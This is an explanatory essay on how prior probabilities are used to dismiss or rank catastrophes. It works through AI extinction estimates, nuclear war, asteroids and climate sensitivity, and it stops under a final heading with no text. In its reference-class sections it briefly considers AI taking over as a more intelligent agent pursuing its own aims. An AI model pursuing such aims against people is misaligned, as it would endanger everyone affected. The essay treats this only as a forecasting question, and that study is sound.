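# Using Prior Probabilities to Dismiss or Rank Unlikely Catastrophes

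## What a prior is and how it enters arguments about catastrophe

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability a person gives to a claim before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Bayesian statisticians treat learning as revising these probabilities in light of evidence. Priors matter most when evidence is scarce, and it is very scarce for human extinction, which has never happened. People still dismiss some extinction risks as too unlikely to worry about, or rank one above another, often based on a probability they held before looking closely at the case.

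In September 2026 a public dispute arose over one such probability. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reprinted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). GDN Online reported that he thought the risk from existing models was low. He did not explain how later models might wipe people out.

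Most critics attacked the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, pointed out that nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, whereas epidemiologists arguing about COVID had populations to study and earlier outbreaks to compare. He wrote that probabilities like Hubinger's are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Such a figure is informally called p(doom), meaning someone's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, though definitions vary. Some people who state a p(doom) concede the critics' point. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts his at 10% to 20% but told CNN that anybody who gives such estimates is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could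 kill us all*.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport treated the post as a confession, then denied that the systems in question (programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out) can become superintelligent on their own. That argument is a reason to think the probability is lower, whereas Gold's complaint would apply just as well to an estimate of 0.1%. Anyone who claims both that nobody can estimate the risk and that the risk is negligible needs to explain the basis for the second claim.

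### Probabilities for events that happen at most once

Part of the uproar came from people interpreting a "10%" chance of catastrophe differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab can use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. To people outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

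Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person believes something. One way to define it is through betting. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains that believing with probability 50% that a hidden coin shows heads means being willing to bet on heads at even odds. By the same reasoning, someone whose credence is 10% should accept a bet that wins nine dollars or more for each dollar staked. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* describes the general problem that a bet on something unverifiable cannot reveal anyone's probability for it, which leaves the betting account incomplete.

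Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, suggest comparing a probability with a known chance, such as a coin flip or a roll of a die, which needs no payout. Someone who gives an outcome a probability between 25% and 50% thinks it is at least as likely as two heads in two flips and no more likely than heads in one flip. Hubinger's lower bound is slightly below the 12.5% chance of three heads in three flips. Wilson and colleagues would also have assessors report how strong the knowledge behind the number is, which partly addresses Gold's worry that the public mistakes a credence for a measurement.

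Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, used a comparison to the opposite effect. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability that AI will drive humanity extinct at between one in five and one in three. Pinker remarked that this makes extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and linked to a betting market. The comparison makes the size of Alexander's number vivid, but taken alone it persuades only readers whose own prior was already low, because Rubio's chances are not evidence about what AI will do.

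An older objection to the whole practice comes from frequentists, who hold that a probability is a frequency over many repetitions. An event that can happen only once has no such frequency, so on their view nobody can say anything rigorous about its probability. Arbital's *Probability interpretations* gives the 2016 US presidential election as an example.

One reply is that frequencies also depend on somebody's judgment. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors reported to the actress Angelina Jolie. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and a doctor who had put her in a different category could have arrived at a different number. This narrows the gap between Jolie's 87% and Hubinger's 10% without closing it: her doctors had many women to count once they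 had chosen the category, and nobody has any AI extinctions to count. Gold is right that the 10% is not a measurement. It doesn't follow that anyone can do without a number of this kind, at least an implicit one. A person who reads the warning, shrugs and carries on is acting as if the probability were small, and has no more data than Hubinger. (Whether governments should act on such numbers is a further question.)

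### Bayes' rule in odds form

The posterior is the probability of a claim after taking a piece of evidence into account. How much it should differ from the prior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the probability of the claim unchanged, however alarming the evidence looks.

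The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, in the form that Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives, is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

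*Bayesian Updating* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022) includes an exercise on Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder with a prior of 1 in 15,000. At least one of certain eye features appears in 70% of people who have the syndrome and 7% of people who don't, a likelihood ratio of 10. Because the prior is so low, a person with such a feature still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome.

Now suppose evidence about a catastrophe also has a likelihood ratio of 10. A sceptic whose prior is 1 in 10,000 starts with odds of 1 to 9,999. The evidence raises these to 10 to 9,999, which gives a posterior of about 1 in 1,000. For a worrier whose prior is 1 in 10, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, and the posterior is 10/19, or about 53%.

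The sceptic and the worrier have accepted the same evidence, agreed on its strength and made no mistake in the arithmetic, but they can still disagree about what to do. If a precaution is justified only when the probability is above 1 in 100, the sceptic would reject it both before and after seeing the evidence, and the worrier would support it both times. Fairly strong evidence has changed neither decision, though it would have changed the decision of someone who started at 1 in 500, whose probability would rise to about 2%. Bringing the sceptic up to the worrier's 53% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11,000. People in this position can argue about the evidence for a long time without noticing that they actually disagree about the prior.

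A prior is the probability assigned before considering a particular piece of evidence, and it can already reflect earlier evidence. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published in August 2026, Robins (2026) explained why his figure had risen from the 3.38% he had published just over a year before. The 3.38% was a posterior when he published it, and it became the prior for everything he learned afterwards. His odds rose from about 0.035 to about 0.211, a sixfold increase. If new evidence accounts for all of that (he may also have rethought some old arguments), he treated the year's events as about six times as probable in a world headed for disaster as in one that is not, which is a claim a critic can examine.

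Hubinger's post, on the other hand, contained only a posterior. A reader who finds 10% absurd cannot tell from it whether Hubinger started with a high prior or started with a low one and updated heavily on recent evidence. Gold's phrase "mostly from priors" is a guess, and may well be a good one, but rebutting a high prior would require a different argument from rebutting a large update.

### Dismissing a risk and ranking it

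Dismissing a risk means judging its probability too low to act on, while ranking it means judging it less probable, or less serious in expectation, than some other risk. People move from one judgment to the other in conversation, although neither implies the other.

According to Scribner, the AI researcher Yann LeCun regards any estimate of p(doom) as a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These views are consistent, because one can rank two probabilities without knowing either, just as one can tell which of two strangers is taller without knowing their heights. But LeCun's ranking does not show that the risk from AI is small enough to ignore, since a danger can be much less likely than nuclear war and still deserve considerable effort. Dismissing a risk requires comparing its probability with a threshold, whereas two risks can be ranked without one,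 provided both are judged for the same kind of outcome, over the same period, and with the same willingness to count speculative routes to disaster.

Sometimes a ranking concerns urgency more than probability. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to a public statement by AI industry leaders. It asked whether extinction from AI was as pressing as a pandemic still under way, the threat of nuclear war over Ukraine and a climate catastrophe that had "very likely already begun".

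A low prior deserves less weight if the person who holds it has avoided thinking about the risk than if it has survived scrutiny. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that climate change was until recently his "anxiety of choice", although he knew that he had thought much less about AI. He had even resisted thinking about it. He wondered whether he could look his young grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to reduce it.

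"Less serious in expectation" refers to expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Gowers gives an example in explaining why a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, wants colleagues to work on AI safety. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world's population. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, which is more than the whole risk for someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000. On that estimate, eliminating the danger altogether would save a little over 800,000 lives in expectation. That is still a large number, so a low prior alone does not settle whether to act.

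Ranking dangers by probability can give a different order from ranking them by expected loss. Suppose a pandemic has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would kill 50 million people, while an extinction risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance and would kill all eight billion. The pandemic is a hundred times as probable, but its expected loss is five million lives and the extinction risk's is eight million. If the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 instead, its expected loss would fall to 800,000 and the pandemic would rank first on both measures. With so little evidence to choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the ranking by expected loss depends on the prior.

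People can disagree about how bad extinction would be. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk into the probability of the hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. For extinction, he notes, the exposure could be all human life from the event until the sun burns out. Counting all of that life, rather than only the eight billion people now alive, multiplies the expected loss enormously without changing the probability.

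### Extinction, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Forecasters commonly define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. Extinction is the death of everyone. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under AI systems that nobody can ever again control. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, warned in the same exchange of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall asked what could be similarly bad, and the definition of existential catastrophe is one attempt at an answer.

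Writers regularly present estimates for one of these outcomes as estimates for another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which Windows Central paraphrased as AI "dooming us all". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10% to 25%. She also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030 instead of a decade away. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) includes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but quotes him on an irreversible loss of control in which "most people could die". That would be both a global and an existential catastrophe, but not extinction, because some people would survive.

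Hubinger's own figures show how misleading this can be. *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026) recounts that before his post, Hubinger had put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. That figure and the later "more than 10%" could both be his view at once, even though they look like a dramatic change of mind. The 80% covers every existential catastrophe and, as Wright quotes it, has no deadline. The 10% is a lower bound, covers only the death of all humans, and has a deadline of 2036.

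Other pairs of numbers do conflict. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of various sizes. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. If AI kills everyone, it also kills a billion people, so the chance of killing everyone cannot be higher. Yet Hubinger's figure for AI killing everyone, over a much shorter period, is more than twice the forecasters' figure for a billion deaths.

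## Choosing the starting probability

Human extinction has no observed frequency, so people estimate a prior in other ways. They count the years without the event, use a much longer record, use the frequency of events that seem similar, or divide the probability evenly among the possibilities. For extinction caused by AI, these methods can give priors from less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 50%.

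### Counting the years without the event

A starting probability is easier to choose for nuclear war than for an AI catastrophe, because there are at least some years of history to count. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and there has been no nuclear exchange in the 81 years since. That record suggests that the probability is low, but it doesn't show that it is zero.

Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the best-known formula for such cases. His rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that an event will happen on the next trial if it has not happened in n trials. With years as the trials, that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. The derivation assumes that the yearly chance of war is fixed but unknown, that the years are independent of one another, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally credible at the start.

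The Jeffreys estimate, named after the British scientist Harold Jeffreys, starts with more weight on probabilities close to 0 and close to 1. A long run without war makes values near 1 very unlikely and leaves most of the weight near 0, so the estimate is lower. After n years without war, it is 0.5/(n + 1), which for nuclear war is 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year.

The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. If the yearly chance of an event were 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of going n years without it, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper limit. For nuclear war, after 81 years without one, the limit is 3/81, or 3.7% a year.

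The gap between 1.2% and 0.6% matters over longer periods. Over the next hundred years, Laplace's rule implies a 55% chance of at least one nuclear exchange, and the Jeffreys prior implies 33%.

Statisticians call priors like these noninformative because they are supposed to have little influence on the result. But Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed that when the count is zero, different noninformative priors give very different results, and one family of them can make the estimate arbitrarily close to zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer Laplace's prior to other noninformative priors. Winkler and colleagues object to all of them, because each assigns a 50% probability to the event being more likely than not in any given trial, and hardly anyone believes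 that about a rare event.

Winkler and colleagues use the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one had such a reaction. Laplace's rule puts the next patient's risk at 1/169, or about 0.6%, which makes the new agent look four times as dangerous as the old one despite its clean record. Winkler and colleagues started from the old agent's 0.15% instead and arrived at 0.022%. Their estimate has its own weakness, because they gave the prior only as much weight as data on 28 patients. If they had given it the weight of 5,000 patients, the estimate would have stayed close to 0.15%, so the strength of a prior matters as well as its value.

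*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises a similar objection about nuclear war. Before any years have passed, n is 0, so the rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year after two countries had the bomb. It would also have given the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The essay proposes picking a sensible chance for the first year, perhaps from the history of all-out wars between the two strongest countries, and lowering it with each year that passes without nuclear war. If the first-year chance is 1 in 50, 81 years without nuclear war lower it to about 0.8%. If it is 1 in 1,000, they lower it only to about 0.09%, because someone who thought war that unlikely already expected a long peace.

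There are no years of data on AI systems more capable than people, so n is 0. Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate then both give 50%, which is the probability they assume before any observations.

Using an upper limit as a cautious estimate can make a danger look smaller, as Winkler and colleagues show with the case of Smith's newborn daughter. She tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had until then produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the test's false-positive rate was set at the upper limit given by the rule of three, and 5.3% if it was set at Winkler and colleagues' best estimate. Using an upper limit for one catastrophe and best estimates for the rest can also distort a ranking.

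### Longer records and survivorship bias

A longer record gives a tighter limit. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the age of our species to set an upper limit on the chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They set t at 200,000 years, a conservative age for *Homo sapiens*, and compared the probability of surviving that long under different rates.

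"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" estimates the natural extinction rate from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. Surviving that long is a million times less probable at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year than at a rate close to zero, so the paper treats higher rates as all but impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, survival is ten times less probable, and the paper concludes with modest confidence that the true rate is lower than that. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, this second limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

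Other evidence is consistent with this limit. Typical species of early humans and their relatives lasted more than half a million years, and asteroids at least 5 km across strike Earth about once every six million years. The smaller supervolcanoes may erupt more often than the limit would allow if every eruption killed everybody, but humans can evidently survive these eruptions. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

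This argument doesn't apply to new technology, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the whole record. Humanity's survival for 200,000 years is no evidence that the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI is low, because our ancestors never faced them. *Extinction of the human species* adds that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible. Applying the million-to-one standard to the 81 years since 1945 rules out only extinction risks from nuclear weapons above about 16% a year.

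Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are well above the natural limit. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. By his estimate, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times the most cautious natural limit. Counting years without a catastrophe gives 1962 the same weight as any other year. The limit remains useful for natural dangers that technology makes worse. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year would need to explain how modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous, or 870 times on the longer record.

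The record may also mislead about natural dangers because of survivorship bias. Whatever the true rate of extinction, observers can only look back on a past in which no catastrophe killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, concluded that estimates based on past frequencies understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record has no such bias.

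Russian roulette illustrates their disagreement. Suppose a woman has survived ten rounds with a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder each time, and wonders whether it holds one bullet or five. She could not have observed her own death, yet her survival is nearly ten million times as probable with one bullet as with five. If she treats it as ordinary evidence, she can be almost certain that there is one bullet. But if something had guaranteed that she would be there to ask, her survival would not be evidence about the number of bullets. They disagree about whether humanity's existence is evidence, like her survival in the ordinary game, or should be taken as given. Nothing seems to have guaranteed that anyone would be here to ask, which favours Thomas's conclusion.

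The dispute makes only a modest difference to the natural limit. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected their calculation by assuming that humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step could happen at any time and extinction were frequent, only species lucky enough to take it early would reach it, and they would see a short record rather than the long one humans see. With this correction, the limits rise by less than a factor of two.

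The record becomes worthless only if the step always takes almost 200,000 years. The authors find that implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe. The bias hardly arises for a nuclear war that leaves survivors, since they could record it.

### Borrowing a record from similar cases

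When a danger has no useful record of its own, people estimate its probability from the record of other cases. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats a new case as belonging to, and the base rate is how often the event happened within that set. Every case belongs to many reference classes with different base rates, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

A 2022 forecasting tournament illustrates the trouble this causes. It brought together subject experts and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, as on natural pandemics and global warming, but disagreed about global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

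In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for extinction caused by AI that surpasses humans at most tasks. He calls the exercise rough, and his numbers are mostly useful because they show how widely the estimates vary.

| Reference class | What it counts | Prior for extinction within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | Inventions that people could reasonably have feared would cause extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% |
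| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0 to 0.056% |
| Newly capable species | Species lost after the arrival of humans or other newly capable animals | 0 to 67% |

The figures for inventions come from the Jeffreys estimate. None of these inventions caused extinction, so the result depends entirely on how many he counted. The formula gives 6.3% for about seven inventions and 0.6% for about eighty. Grouping similar inventions together therefore produces a higher risk than listing them separately, even though the historical record is the same.

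The 67% in the last row is the share of large-animal genera that died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of four genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other three. The average is 17% over all four genera and 0.9% over all 72 genera of primates.

Sceptics prefer a class of failed predictions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, reported that doubters there compared AI to earlier technologies, such as the internet, that had less economic impact than people predicted. A broader version groups predictions of AI catastrophe with earlier failed predictions of doom. If there have been 200 predictions of human extinction and all were wrong, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 0.5% chance of being right. With 2,000, the chance would be about 0.05%.

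This class has a serious flaw because a correct prediction of extinction would leave nobody to add it to the list. Limiting the class to "failed predictions" also selects cases by how they turned out. A fairer class would include all predictions of extinction, but anyone using it would have to decide whether a preacher's calculation from scripture belongs with a warning from engineers about a machine they are building.

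Freitas-Groff also tried extrapolating from recorded AI accidents to one that kills eight billion people. Most of the statistical distributions he fitted gave a yearly chance of zero. One with a fat tail, meaning that outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme, gave up to 1 in 10,000. None of them fitted the data properly. The blogger titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that such an exercise was bound to fail because AI has killed few people so far and the worry is about future systems. Extrapolation is unreliable even for terrorism, where researchers have records of more than 13,000 attacks. Their trend implies about a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within fifty years, but if the trend line bent down very slightly, the chance would be at least a thousand times lower.

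Averaging the classes does not remove the problem, because the result depends on the type of average. Freitas-Groff weighted the classes by how informative he found them and got about 4% with an ordinary average, but about 0.03% with a geometric average, which gives more influence to very small numbers.

Critics call this reference class tennis, because each side keeps answering the other with its own examples. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Still, some classes are better than others. Perhaps most importantly, the reason for fearing the new case should apply to the old ones. People fear AI largely because a more intelligent agent pursuing its own aims might take what others need to live. That reason applies to the arrival of humans among other animals, but not to asteroids, and only poorly to past inventions, which had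 no aims.

The comparison with species also has weaknesses. Humans killed off other animals partly through hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI, and people have a say in the design of AI, while mammoths had none in the design of humans. The comparison does suggest that sudden arrivals do more damage, since humans wiped out 62% to 80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

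A forecaster should also be able to decide which cases belong to a class without knowing how they turned out. Someone looking for extinctions would naturally choose large extinct animals, but for mammals as a whole, Freitas-Groff projects a loss of about 16% of species within a century, far below 67%. The event being counted also has to resemble the event being forecast. He finds that 58.5% of car models have a recall within fifty years, but a recall is very different from a catastrophe. If a small change in the definition changes the probability by a factor of ten or more, as it does for both inventions and species, the class supports only a broad range.

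On these criteria, "I know a doomsday cult" arguments do worst, and inventions and newly capable species both deserve some weight. Freitas-Groff considers a single-digit or low double-digit percentage risk consistent with the history. An estimate much above 50% has to rely on what humans did to large animals and ignore the other great apes. Getting down to a few in a million requires relying on known extinction threats and almost nothing else.

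### Dividing the probability evenly

Someone who trusts none of these classes may fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. This works well for a fair die, which has six faces, but there is no agreed way to list the possible futures of AI. If the only two outcomes listed are that AI causes human extinction or that it doesn't, extinction gets 1/2. Splitting survival into flourishing and living without control of our future lowers that to 1/3, and adding the possibility that AI never becomes powerful enough to matter lowers it to 1/4. A pessimist could just as easily split extinction into several kinds and raise its total probability.

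Dividing time differently causes the same problem. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists whose region has gone a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives her a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. Her colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They have the same data, but their priors differed. Before seeing any data, she gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, while he gave each single year a 1/2 chance of being quiet and the whole decade 1/11.

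Sevilla and Erdil propose a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After T years without an event, the chance of another t years without one is T/(T + t). For nuclear war, this puts the chance of an exchange next year at 1/82, again about 1.2%. They warn that the formula still gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Giving an unprecedented event a 50% chance because nobody can know its probability leads to implausible conclusions. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests asking people who do this for the chance of a total nuclear war in the next hundred years, in the hundred years after that, and in the two centuries combined. If they say 50% each time, their answers are consistent only if war must happen in both centuries or in neither, which is implausible.

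Spreading belief evenly over the possible values of a probability, as Laplace did, is no more neutral. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that this makes a chance between 0 and 0.0001 exactly as credible as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, even though many processes succeed only in rare cases and few have a chance so close to 34.56%. One could instead spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, but then somebody has to choose a minimum value. The average probability is about 7% if the minimum is 1 in a million, and about 3.6% if it is 1 in a trillion.

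The 50/50 mistake also has a milder version. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Ed was right to be modest about his knowledge, but not knowing a subject is no reason to think that a particular dramatic event in it is likely. Indifference also can't settle whether to start near 50% or start low for AI, a question Ben Garfinkel has raised.

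### Signs that someone chose the prior to fit the conclusion

Because there are many reference classes to start from, people can easily pick one that supports what they already believe. A sign of this is that they name a single class and don't mention any rival, even to reject it. "People have always thought the world was ending" and "look what we did to the mammoths" are both examples, and each would sound much weaker next to the other. Freitas-Groff's numbers are rough, but he lists reasons for and against each class and invites readers to change the weights.

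It is also a warning sign when someone calls a catastrophe "vanishingly unlikely" without giving a number. Nobody can multiply that phrase by a likelihood ratio or compare it with a threshold, so the speaker can keep using it whatever the evidence turns out to be. A number alone isn't enough, though. Evan Hubinger gave a figure of "more than 10%" in his post, but he didn't name a reference class or a starting probability.

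None of this proves that a prior is wrong, since people sometimes reach a sound number for bad reasons, but it does suggest what to ask them. Someone who cites the mammoths should be able to explain why the other great apes, which aren't known to have wiped out any species, don't belong in the same class. If they cite failed prophecies, they should be able to say how a true one could have been recognized beforehand.

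## Working out how far the evidence can move the prior

A badly chosen prior does little harm if strong evidence follows. A few weeks of observations will usually settle a disagreement about whether an asteroid will hit Earth, but people can argue for years about whether AI will kill everyone without changing their views. Climate change lies between these cases, because decades of research have made the prior less important, though it still matters.

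### Asteroids

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid that might hit Earth in ten years. Their first observations fix its orbit only roughly, so on the day of the possible impact it could be anywhere along a band a million kilometres long. Earth is about 12,700 km across. If Earth lies inside the band and every position along the band is equally likely, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. Further observations shorten the band. Once it is down to 100,000 km, the chance is about 13% if Earth is still inside it and close to zero if Earth is not. The probability of an impact can therefore rise for weeks and then drop sharply.

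Suppose the earlier sceptic and worrier, who start at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, see new measurements that are a million times less probable if the asteroid will hit than if it will miss. The sceptic ends at about 1 in 10 billion and the worrier at about 1 in 9 million, so neither has any reason to build a shelter. If the measurements are instead ten million times more probable if the asteroid will hit, the sceptic ends at about 99.9% and the worrier even closer to certainty.

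The worrier's odds are still about 1,100 times the sceptic's, although no decision now depends on the difference. The measurements did not change that ratio because Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by the same likelihood ratio.

Such large ratios are possible because everybody accepts the same laws of motion, and under those laws an asteroid that will hit and one that will miss appear in measurably different places long before the predicted date. Astronomers on a planet that had never been hit could do the same calculation, so a lack of precedent does not by itself prevent people from updating their priors.

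### Two neutral priors for climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, written S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It matters for judging catastrophe because continued emissions would be far more dangerous on a planet that warms by 6°C per doubling than on one that warms by 3°C. The basic formula is

S = F/λ

F is the extra heating from the doubling, about 4 watts per square metre. The feedback strength, λ, is the additional heat the planet sheds to space for each degree it warms, in watts per square metre. Climate scientists usually give λ a minus sign, which makes no difference here. If λ is 1.3, S is about 3.1°C. Halving λ doubles S, so when λ is small, a small uncertainty in it becomes a large uncertainty about warming.

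Someone who wants a neutral prior has to choose which quantity to be neutral about. They could treat every value of S from 1°C to 10°C as equally credible, or every value of λ over the matching range, from 4 down to 0.4. Under the first prior, the probability that S is above 6°C is 44%. Under the second, it is only 7%, because those values of S correspond to values of λ between 0.4 and 0.67.

For the data, take an estimate by Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. From the physics of clouds, water vapour and other processes, they put λ at 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the errors follow a bell curve, this evidence is about five times less probable if λ is 0.5, which would make S 8°C, than if λ is 1.3. Applying Bayes' rule to every value in the range gives these results:

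| Highest S considered | Prior | Chance of S above 6°C before the data | Chance after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | Flat on λ | 7% | 6% |
| 10°C | Flat on S | 44% | 23% |
| 20°C | Flat on λ | 12% | 7% |
| 20°C | Flat on S | 74% | 35% |

With the same data, the flat prior on S leaves four or five times as much probability above 6°C. It also makes the answer depend heavily on its upper limit. Raising that limit from 10°C to 20°C adds 12 percentage points to the chance of extreme warming without any new observations.

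Frame, Booth and colleagues drew attention to this problem in *Constraining climate forecasts* (2005). Using a flat prior on S and observations of recent warming and of the heat absorbed by the ocean, they found a 95% upper limit of 11.6°C. In 2014 they published a correction that raised the limit to 14.5°C, after the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis pointed out that they had miscalculated how probable the observations were under different assumptions. They maintained that their main conclusion still stood, which was that different priors explained much of the wide disagreement between published upper limits.

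Few people disputed that conclusion. julesandjames' *comment on frame et al* (2006), a post on the climate scientist James Annan's blog, praised the demonstration before criticising the paper. The dispute was over which prior to use. Frame and colleagues had proposed that anyone estimating S use a flat prior on it. According to Climate Audit's *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity* (2014), a post on a blog critical of mainstream climate science, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted the proposal in its 2007 report. As a result, most of the observational estimates in the report had very high upper limits.

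Annan and Julia Hargreaves replied in 2011 that the flat prior on S had "unacceptable properties". Many estimates at the time gave sensitivities above 6°C a probability of more than 5%. With priors they considered reasonable, including one with a long tail of high values, the 95% upper limit was close to 4°C. They added that this would greatly change projections of economic losses, which can depend heavily on the small chance of extreme warming. The economist Martin Weitzman based a theorem on this dependence.

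I think Annan and Hargreaves were right about the flat prior on S. Before any data, it makes a sensitivity between 6°C and 10°C as credible as one between 2°C and 6°C, and few people who knew the physics would have believed that. But a flat prior on λ isn't neutral either, since it makes high sensitivities improbable from the outset. Annan and Hargreaves conceded that no prior can represent complete ignorance. Their own approach starts from expert opinion, which risks counting evidence twice. If the experts formed their opinion partly from the warming of the past century, that warming cannot also serve as new evidence.

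The climate scientist Judith Curry drew a more radical conclusion from the same concession in *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (2011). She argued that ignorance about S was too deep for a single probability distribution, and that climate models were too flawed to supply one. She preferred methods that give a lower and an upper bound on how far the evidence supports a claim. Giving bounds is more honest than giving one precise figure when the answer changes fourfold with the prior. But reporting the results under several defensible priors serves much the same purpose, and also shows readers which assumption causes the spread.

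Leaving the prior out is not a solution. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) showed that many of the informal estimates they examined from other researchers were equivalent to Bayesian calculations with an unstated prior.

### How more evidence reduced the disagreement

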